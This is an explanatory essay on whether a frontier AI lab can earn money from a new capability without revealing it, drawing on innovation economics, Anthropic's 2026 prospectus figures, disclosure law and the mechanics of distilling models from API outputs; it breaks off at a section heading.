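# Can an AI lab profit from a breakthrough without exposing it?

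## Why does selling an AI capability make it hard to keep secret?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability. The best-known labs mainly sell large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and from practice on tasks to answer questions, write code and carry out longer pieces of work. A finished model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading labs mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models.

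Sometimes a lab gets a model to do something that no earlier model could do. This new ability is a capability, which is distinct from the method that produced it. Selling the capability earns the lab money but also lets competitors see what the model can do.

### What a lab sells, and what it buys

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) list three sources of income for models with private weights. The first is API access, in which a customer's software sends text to the model over the internet and the lab charges by the amount of text processed. The second is subscriptions to consumer services such as ChatGPT, and the third is fees for adapting a model to a company's own data. Labs also build finished products such as coding assistants around their models. In a statement quoted by Constellation Research, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company has added a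 free tier that earns money from advertising and commerce. She expects licensing and payment by results to follow as AI moves into fields like drug discovery.

Much of the money goes on compute, the computing power labs need to train, study and run models. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts by the start of 2026, and its revenue tracked that growth, The American Bazaar reported, citing Friar. The research group Epoch AI finds that labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, so revenue from current customers in effect funds the search for the next model. Customers also supply information. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists real-world feedback and a view of demand, along with revenue, as things the company gains when more people use its models. A lab that keeps a model to itself gives up both the revenue and the information.

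### Three different secrets

A lab with a breakthrough might want to hide that the capability exists, how the model behaves, and how the lab made it. These secrets leak by different routes and at different speeds.

Competitors learn that a capability exists as soon as a lab announces it. This knowledge is valuable because labs spend their research budgets on many lines of work that may lead nowhere, and news that one has succeeded shows them where to spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running time that many people thought out of reach until Roger Bannister beat it in 1954. Its example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). Several other labs had their own reasoning models within months.

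Every answer shows the customer a little of the model's behaviour, meaning what it replies to a given question, how it approaches a task, and where it fails. A competitor with an account can see as much of this as it is willing to pay for.

The method covers the weights, the training data and the algorithms. In principle a sale reveals none of it, since an API customer receives text and not the weights. It leaks instead through theft, publications, and researchers who talk to friends at other companies or go to work for them. So a lab that sells API access and publishes nothing about its training has given up the first secret, is gradually giving up the second, and may still hold the third.

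### Arrow's paradox

Economists worked on this problem long before AI labs existed. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information and argued that information is a very awkward commodity for both the seller and the buyer.

Copying information costs almost nothing. Without special legal protection, a single purchaser can reproduce it and destroy the seller's monopoly, so the owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information privately. Arrow pointed out that even this may not be worth much, because other people may be able to exploit the information better than its owner can. OpenAI's history gives some support to his point. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) recalls that the company launched ChatGPT as a research preview to find out what people would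 do with it, and that nobody foresaw the scale of what followed.

Under what economists now call Arrow's information paradox, a buyer does not know what information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they have no reason to pay. Property rights would solve this if the seller could keep control of how the buyer uses the information, but Arrow doubted that any law could fully secure that control. Using information productively tends to reveal it, employees carry it from firm to firm, and it is hard to define where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. He gave the example of a metal that turns out to resist high heat. The discoverer might manage to charge everyone who uses the metal for that property. But another inventor who hears the news and starts testing chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and a patent system able to charge for that would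 have to be impossibly complex. An AI lab that reads a competitor's announcement is in the same position as this second inventor.

A lab that tried to sell its training recipe to another lab would face the full paradox, because the buyer would want to hear the recipe before agreeing on a price. API access partly avoids this. A customer can try the model on a few real problems for little money, judge its worth, and buy more without receiving the weights. The trial does reveal the model's behaviour. The lab solves the buyer's problem by exposing the first two secrets while keeping the third, which works well as long as competitors cannot rebuild the product from its behaviour alone.

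### Who earns the profit from an invention

*Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) asks why innovating firms often earn so little while imitators, customers and other companies do well. A later revision, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the medical scanner that the British company EMI developed from the work of its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield. Radiology had seen no comparable advance since the discovery of X-rays. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years, and by the eighth year had left the business to later entrants.

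Much of Teece's explanation concerns how easily others can imitate an invention. He uses the term appropriability for the degree to which an innovator can keep the profits, which depends on the technology and the law. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup is well protected, while the simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimisation problems, is hard to protect because any programmer can use it after reading a description. Trade secrecy works only if a firm can release its product to the public without revealing the underlying technology. Knowledge that has been written down, or codified, spreads easily and is exposed to espionage. Tacit knowledge, which people can demonstrate but have never put into words, spreads slowly. A frontier lab has both kinds. Its model weights are codified in a file that works for whoever copies it, but some of the skill of running a large training job exists only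 in the heads of the staff.

In one of Teece's cases, which looks a lot like API access, the innovator sells widely and keeps its secret. Companies that license petrochemical processes often supply a catalyst with each plant. The licensee can use the catalyst but cannot work out how to make it, because its important properties come from its physical structure, and chemical analysis does not reveal how that structure is made. The licensee still depends on the innovator, who can cut off supply if the licensee breaks the contract.

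Teece's other main factor is complementary assets, the things an invention needs before it can earn money, such as manufacturing, distribution, marketing and after-sales support. When an invention is easy to imitate, the profit tends to go to whoever controls the scarce complementary assets. Jamison and Yu cite recent work by Azoulay and colleagues that applies this point to AI, where weak appropriability makes such assets more important. The most obvious one is compute. Epoch AI argues that even a lab that perfectly understood a competitor's new method on the day of release would still need to launch its own training run, which might take three months, while the leader continued to advance. It doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. If that is right, a leak does a lab much less harm when the competitors who benefit are short of compute than when they have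 as much as the lab does.

### What research managers say protects an invention

Two large American surveys asked how well different methods protect an innovation. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a 1983 survey in which 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of manufacturing business rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 industrial research labs. To get a less subjective measure than a rating, the researchers asked what share of a firm's recent innovations each method had protected effectively. Both surveys treated new products separately from new processes (ways of making things).

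| Means of protection | 1983, products (1–7) | 1983, processes (1–7) | 1994, products | 1994, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Patents against copying | 4.33 | 3.52 | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Fast learning from production | 5.09 | 5.02 | – | – |
| Manufacturing capability | – | – | 45.6% | 43.0% |

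Lead time, the period before a competitor matches the innovation, rated well in both surveys, while patents rated poorly outside a few industries such as drugs. The most relevant result for AI labs is the 1983 rating of secrecy, which managers placed above patents for protecting processes but below every other method for protecting products. Levin and colleagues attributed the low rating for products to firms wanting to advertise a new product and get it to customers, which also lets competitors examine it. Secrecy about a product is therefore "both difficult and undesirable". In these terms, a model on sale is a product and the training recipe behind it is a process.

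Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that appeared in both the 1983 and 1994 surveys. Secrecy was not among the top two means of protecting products in any of them in 1983, but by 1994 it was in 24. The team did not know why, but they observed that a firm may use secrecy before a product goes on sale and patents, marketing or lead time afterwards. Secrecy could therefore score well without contradicting the earlier explanation.

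The managers in the first survey also rated ways of learning about a competitor's product. They rated doing their own research highest, at 5.00, followed by reverse engineering (taking the product apart to see how it works) at 4.83. Licensing scored 4.62 and hiring the competitor's researchers 4.08. Reverse engineering scored lower for processes, at 4.07, because outsiders cannot buy and dismantle them. In 89 of 129 industries, the typical estimate for duplicating a major unpatented product was one to three years, and in 105 of 127 it cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research.

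These figures are manufacturers' opinions from more than thirty years ago, so they may not fully apply to AI. Attitudes also vary by country. Japanese managers who answered the same questions as the Americans in the 1990s ranked secrecy last among the major methods and patents near the top. The reasoning about products and processes probably applies to AI better than the scores do. The imitation times may well overstate how long a frontier lab can stay ahead, given how soon other reasoning models followed o1.

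### Where AI differs

Selling access to a language model gives competitors material for copying it, because its output is text, which is also what language models learn from. A competitor can ask the model many questions, collect the answers, and train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation. Reverse engineering normally requires someone to work out how a product does what it does, but distillation lets the competitor skip much of that work because its model learns the behaviour by imitation. By contrast, a hospital that bought an EMI scanner got pictures of the inside of the body, which would not have helped it build a scanner no matter how many it collected.

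This changes the value of the second secret. Most products' behaviour gives clues about how they were made, but a language model's outputs can also be used to train a substitute, and the lab sells those outputs by volume.

The other difference appears when a model becomes good at AI research itself. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research examine internal deployment, which they define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most valuable internal use to be automating AI researchers, who are a lab's scarcest and most expensive staff. A lab that went from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions could speed up its own progress so much that income from selling access would matter little by comparison. It would then have a reason to keep the model off the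 market so that competitors couldn't get the same help.

That was a forecast when they wrote it, and it rests more on argument than on measurement. The labs now plan along similar lines. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a share sale on October 26, 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, gives the document a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and takes the company's core business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the help labs got from their own models was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

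Such a model is both a process and a product, the two categories the surveys distinguished. The lab uses it as a process for making the next model, and firms have found processes easiest to keep secret. But once the lab sells it as a product, a competitor's engineers can subscribe and use it to develop their own next model. By contrast, EMI's competitors could study its scanner, but owning one did not make their engineers faster at designing scanners. How much a competitor gains depends on its compute, because running many copies of a model on research problems is expensive, and on whether the lab's own staff have a better version than the one on sale.

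### Four options

A lab that has made a much stronger model can sell it through subscriptions and API access to almost anyone who pays. Selling this widely earns the most in the near term and brings the most feedback. But competitors learn at once that the capability exists, and they can buy the model's answers, limited only by their budgets and their ability to hide the purchases.

A lab can limit who buys the capability, for instance by releasing it only to a short list of approved customers, or what buyers see, for instance by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. These limits shrink the market but slow the spread of knowledge about how the capability works. What the capability does usually gets out anyway, since it is hard to find customers for a product without telling them what it does.

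The lab can keep the model inside the company and use it for research or for work whose results it sells in some other form. All three secrets can then survive for a time, though departing staff or thieves could expose them. The lab has to pay for its compute without revenue from selling the model. It also has to be good at exploiting the model on its own, which Arrow expected a private owner to find difficult.

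The lab can also wait, and sell the model only when a competitor is close to matching it or a better model is ready to replace it inside the lab. Waiting keeps the lab's other options open, but it loses revenue and feedback in the meantime. A competitor may also reach the same capability first, announce it, and sign up the customers.

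## How much does a lab need its customers' money, and could investors replace it?

A lab that keeps a model off the market has to find another way to pay for its compute. Outsiders long had to guess how much that compute cost, because the leading independent labs were private companies that published few accounts. Outsiders learned much more in October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. An amended version on November 2 added third-quarter results.

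### What customers paid for at Anthropic

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.286 billion, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost a little over half of the 2026 revenue. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment-research firm, gives quarterly figures from the amended prospectus. The first-quarter compute cost and operating result in the table below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

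| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two items, according to the amendment quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company had rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and it booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The press also reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half. Nearly all of that was an accounting loss, recorded because Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares and those notes rose in value with the company.

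Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half, that Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment, and that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. According to Sacra, that reserve had reached $131.9 billion by the end of September, and Anthropic could borrow another $14.8 billion. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised from investors since the company's founding. By these figures, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, and customers had covered almost all its other spending.

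Most of the compute went on research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the first-half bill went on serving customers. That fits the $2.4 billion that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives as the cost of serving them, which is about 27% of the bill. (Kahn's article also puts research compute at $9.7 billion. That is more than the whole compute bill, so it is probably the full research budget, including salaries.)

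So each dollar of sales cost Anthropic about 15 cents to serve. If it had sold nothing in those six months, it would have saved $2.4 billion in serving costs but lost $16.3 billion in revenue, leaving it almost $14 billion worse off. That is about twice what it spent on compute for everything other than serving customers. Anthropic's sales therefore paid for developing its next model, with money left over for staff and marketing.

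### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has also signed contracts for years of future compute, and press totals for them vary widely because reporters counted different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds up capacity by the year it becomes available. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) uses a leaked draft of the prospectus and includes deals Anthropic was still negotiating.

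| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from the main suppliers | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of capacity starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven service agreements and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts, more than $160 billion of chips through Broadcom, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation | Parekh |
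| About $800 billion | Compute commitments in the October prospectus as a whole | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases signed by the time of the November amendment | Rijo |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions an estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments that even the largest total leaves out.

Tully finds that Anthropic must pay about $441 billion, or 70% of the $630 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. But many of its customers' contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, roughly two months of sales at the October rate.

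By a rough estimate, Anthropic could last two years without customers. The payments on its contracts start fairly small. Sacra lists $69.8 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and a total of $447.5 billion due before 2031, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's reserve and the $81.3 billion from its November share sale come to about $210 billion. If the payments after the first year were spread evenly up to 2031, they would be about $116 billion a year, and the contracts alone would use up most of the money by the autumn of 2028. Salaries would take much of the remainder. The estimate ignores new fundraising and any income from renting out spare computers. It also includes a reserve that investors provided after they had seen the sales.

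A lab that wanted to keep pace with its competitors would run out of money sooner. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculates for Epoch AI that Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualized rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year.

### How other labs pay for their compute

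OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it has not yet published a prospectus. It submitted a draft to the regulator confidentially in June 2026 and warned that a listing might take a while, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. *Edition 15*, an industry analyst's newsletter (Patience, 2026), puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) at closer to $50 billion than the $70 billion in earlier reports. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October. OpenAI, too, would have a great deal of income to replace if it stopped selling, though its revenue figure does not show how much of its costs customers cover.

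Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses. In 2024, Google's parent, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $100 billion and Meta made $62 billion, mostly from advertising, according to their annual accounts. Google also designs its own AI chips and can put its models into Search, Android and its office software without selling access to them separately. In October 2026, Meta relied even less on selling its models. It had just released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, and a few days later it gave away the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open. Patience observes that Meta makes no money directly from either model and has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell them.

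Withholding a model would leave most of Alphabet's and Meta's revenue untouched, and it would be hard to spot in their accounts. Alphabet, for example, reports much of its general AI research in a catch-all line with other central costs, so an outsider could not easily tell an unreleased model from any other project. Shareholders in both companies still expect a return on AI spending, but Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes there, and two founders hold a majority at Alphabet.

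Among AI labs, Safe Superintelligence comes closest to relying on investors alone. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe AI system far more capable than people. Investors put in $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The company had no revenue or published model for them to judge, so they were mainly betting on the founders' records.

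Safe Superintelligence raised its $3 billion without a product, but that would have paid for only about four weeks of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that such comparisons overstate the gap in money for basic research, because bigger labs spend much of theirs on serving customers, sales staff and research into product features. Anthropic's accounts are evidence against this, at least by 2026. Over six months, it had about $6.5 billion of compute left after serving customers, more than twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in those two rounds.

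### What investors need to see

Investors have enough money to replace what customers pay. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than twice what customers had paid the company in the previous nine months. Almost all of it went to the company rather than to existing shareholders, who were selling only about 3% of the shares on offer when Anthropic (2026) announced the terms.

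Before the filing, analysts listed what they wanted to learn from it. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* lists the gross margin (the revenue left after the cost of serving customers), the cash flow, the share of sales that comes from the largest customers, and how much usage customers have committed to. 22V Research (2026) adds the average price of a million tokens, the small units of text by which labs bill. It also reports investors' worry that the government might step in after a large AI-assisted cyberattack. Apart from that worry, these are all questions about sales, which a lab with no customers could not answer.

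Sales are good evidence, even for investors who can't judge a model's mathematics or code, because customers have tested the product and paid with their own money. Growth in spending by existing customers is better evidence, since it means they found more work for the model after trying it. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900.

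Revenue figures can still mislead. According to Patience, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that two customers supplied around a fifth of Anthropic's first-half revenue. Annualised revenue is weaker evidence than audited sales, because it multiplies one month's revenue by twelve and labs calculate it in different ways. Investors still react to it. Shares in chipmakers and data-centre companies fell when the *Financial Times* published the lower figure for OpenAI.

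Anthropic's valuation gives a rough test of how much growth matters. In October, bankers were discussing $2 trillion. The company then told investors that its growth had slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, from almost 150% in the second, and some of them indicated that $1.4–1.5 trillion was more realistic. On November 10 it set a price range that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). But AI shares were falling generally at the time, so the slowdown does not explain the whole drop. The valuation also recovered with no new sales figures, so investors were clearly paying for much more than current sales. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and on November 19 they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

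Some of the money comes from a lab's own suppliers. Parekh reports that AI chip suppliers provided $26 billion around the time of the offering. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all large investors in Anthropic, and they also rent it computers, buy its models and compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that these suppliers might learn enough about its operations and computing needs to adjust their own strategies. This is a serious problem for a lab with a secret, because the investors with the best reasons to fund an unseen model, and the technical staff to assess it, include the competitors the lab is hiding it from.

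### Showing a result without giving access

A lab that wants to convince investors without selling a model faces a milder version of Arrow's paradox, because an investor needs to know that the training recipe works but doesn't need to see it.

Mathematics suits this purpose well. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is usually much quicker, and a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language. A published proof shows readers that the lab can produce it, without letting them question the model further. One proof also gives a competitor very little text to train on. In July 2025 OpenAI published an experimental model's solutions to five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, though the result is modest by the standards of 2026. Outsiders could check the solutions themselves, even though the company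 said it would not release a model with that level of ability for many months.

Mathematicians used the same approach when their methods were trade secrets. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each man set the other thirty problems. All of Fior's problems required solving cubic equations. Tartaglia solved them within hours, which showed that he had a general method, but he kept it to himself for another four years. He then told Gerolamo Cardano, who had promised secrecy but published it in 1545.

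One advantage of the contest over a proof that a lab chooses to publish is that the opponent picked the problems. A lab can try a thousand problems, announce the one success, and leave out how much compute it took and how much its staff helped. An investor could avoid some of this by supplying unpublished problems and setting a deadline for the answers. In principle, the investor could also check which model did the work. Sacra describes FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, which uses cryptography to verify, without revealing the weights, that an output came from a particular model. The lab has to commit to the model beforehand, so it cannot later substitute another model or a team of mathematicians. Anthropic calls FlashProve intermediate research and has no plans to deploy it.

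Results in other sciences take longer to confirm. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents (copies of the model working on their own) had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system. Researchers are still investigating what the enzymes do. An investor can't determine the value of such a discovery just by reading about it.

Even a perfect demonstration leaves out most of what Morningstar and 22V Research wanted to know, including how many people would pay for the model, what they would pay, and how soon a competitor would undercut the price. It might persuade investors who believe that very capable AI will be worth almost any amount, which is roughly the bet Safe Superintelligence's backers made. Public markets have been harder to persuade. Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator, gave up a planned listing in October 2026 after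 asking investors to value it at more than $30 billion on $51 million of annual revenue. Firmus is not an AI lab, and its growth targets depended on billions of dollars it had yet to raise, but a lab with only a proof to show would be asking investors for even more trust.

If the lab publishes a proof, competitors also learn that the capability exists. The lab can avoid this by showing the result only to a few investors, under a confidentiality agreement. This is fairly simple for a private company but harder for a listed one.

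### What a listed company must disclose

A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus with its accounts and the main risks to its business. Investors can sue if the prospectus misstates something important or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A company may submit drafts in confidence, but AllMind explains that the company must publish all of them at least 15 days before presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic published its drafts on October 26 and started its presentations exactly 15 days later, on November 10.

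These rules led Anthropic to disclose some information about its internal progress. Rijo found a new warning in the November amendment, in which Anthropic wrote that, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy called "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Competitors could learn from this that the company expected its own models to speed up its research considerably. The warning gave no method, and Rijo mentions no model name or test score in it. A prospectus can evidently reveal that a capability is close without revealing much about how it works.

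After listing, a company must publish accounts every quarter and report certain events within days, such as a major contract or the departure of a chief executive. A research breakthrough is not one of those events. American law imposes no general duty to announce all important news at once, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence is not fraud under the main rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can be. A lab could say nothing about an unreleased model, but it would take a serious legal risk if it told shareholders that its best model was already on sale.

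A listed lab that planned to fund a hidden model by selling shares would face pressure to disclose the model when it sold them. A company that sells new shares while hiding news that would change their price risks lawsuits, and its executives may not trade on what they know. Regulation FD also stops a listed company from passing important news to selected investors unless it tells everyone or the recipients agree to keep the secret, and those who agree can't trade on it either. The lab could instead raise the money before it had anything to hide, and live on the reserve.

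Competitors could also learn from a lab's accounts. If research spending climbed while sales stalled, they could suspect that the lab was keeping something for itself. Mowshowitz pointed out that readers could work out much of Anthropic's third-quarter results before the company published them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further than the law requires, proposing that labs publish how they divide their compute and how much of their AI research the AI itself performs. Such figures would help the public follow what labs are doing and make a large project harder to hide.

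Once a lab is listed, shareholders might press it to sell a model it was holding back, but they would have little leverage at Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Its founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Shareholders could still sell their shares, which would make Anthropic's next fundraising more expensive.

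### Holding back only the newest model

The two-year estimate above assumes that Anthropic loses every customer. But a lab that withholds its newest model can keep selling older ones, and labs already sell several models at once. According to Sacra's price list, Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had withheld Fable 5.1, many of that model's buyers would probably have bought Opus 5.5 instead.

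Anthropic's sales rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If withholding its newest models had kept sales flat, it would have given up that amount for the quarter, or about 4% of its cash reserve. Selling nothing would have meant giving up $17 billion. Withholding the models would also have saved some of the company's compute spending, which rose by $4.3 billion over the same period, partly because it had to rent expensive capacity at short notice. The accounts don't show how much of this increase went to serving customers and how much to research, but when chips are scarce, extra sales bring in less profit than the 15-cent average.

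Flat sales are only a guess. Sales could rise if customers keep finding new uses for the older models, as they had all year, or fall if customers leave. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from customers who pay for what they use, and Sacra notes that many companies hold accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work to whichever has the better model. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter largely to this switching, as users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Sales still grew by 47%, so a few months with a weaker product did not drive customers away in large numbers.

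Falling prices are the slower danger. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Patience argues that open-weight models can hold down what labs charge without winning many customers, since buyers can always point to the cheaper option. Older models differ less from open-weight models than new ones do, so if a lab withheld every new model for a year or two, its remaining products would be worth less and less.

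Selling only to some customers also loses revenue. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7–2.3 billion. Cutting them all off would hurt the company, but much less than closing to everyone.

A lab with Anthropic's reserves can afford to hold back one model for a few months, using investors' money to cover the shortfall. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the lab gains from the longer lead. Investors are much less likely to keep funding the lab through several years of flat or falling sales, because the growth that led them to invest would have stopped and the largest compute bills would be coming due.

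## How can a rival copy abilities from a model's answers?

A lab that holds back only its newest model still sells its older ones, which leaves them open to distillation. In distillation, a student model trains on examples supplied by a teacher model. Labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers. A rival can do the same with a model it doesn't own, although it has much less access to the teacher than the owner does.

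### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google and wanted to transfer what a large, slow model had learned to a small one that was cheap enough to run for many users. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and they noticed that the probabilities of wrong answers are informative too. An image classifier may assign a very low probability to "garbage truck" for a picture of a BMW, but that probability is still many times higher than the one it assigns to "carrot".

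A language model does the same with the next word. Suppose it is completing "The cat sat on the" and can choose only between *mat*, *sofa* and *carrot*. It first computes a score *z* for each word and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together, as these invented scores show:

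| | *mat* | *sofa* | *carrot* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability at *T* = 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Probability at *T* = 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The student then trains to reduce the following loss, where *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, both at the same raised temperature:

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. At a temperature of 1, the student would learn little except that *mat* is right, because the other words hardly affect the sum. At a temperature of 4, the other words have a third of the weight, so the student also learns that a cat is more likely to sit on a sofa than on a carrot. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

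Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the probabilities the large one gave each digit, it made 74. The team then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted a single number in the network, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although its training had included none. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

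### Learning from text alone

An API customer usually sees only the words the model chose. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes that newsletter, points out that this rules out the original form of distillation. The rival instead fine-tunes a model of its own on the answers, which means giving an already trained model some further training on a smaller set of examples. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) states the usual objective:

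$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is a question, *y* is the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability that the student, with weights *θ*, would give exactly that answer. Models write one token at a time, so training raises the probability of each of the teacher's tokens, given the question and the tokens before it.

In the cat example, the teacher would nearly always write *mat*. If the student gives *mat* a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69, and raising the probability to 90% cuts the loss to 0.11. But the word *mat* doesn't show that *sofa* is a better second choice than *carrot*. The rival could learn this by asking the same question many times, but it would see *sofa* only about once in 56 answers and *carrot* about once in 3,000. A rival with only text therefore needs more examples than the model's owner would.

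### Why the working teaches more than the answer

Text can make up for some of this if it includes the reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A student model that trains on bare answers therefore gets at most three digits from each problem, and it can lower its loss by memorising them. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems. A student model can learn to produce each of those tokens from the ones before it.

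The steps also make the problem easier to solve. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, so without intermediate steps it has to get from question to answer almost in one go. R1's traces also contain checks and changes of direction, which people usually leave out when they write up a solution.

Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Most closed labs now hide their models' reasoning traces, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

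### The teacher as grader

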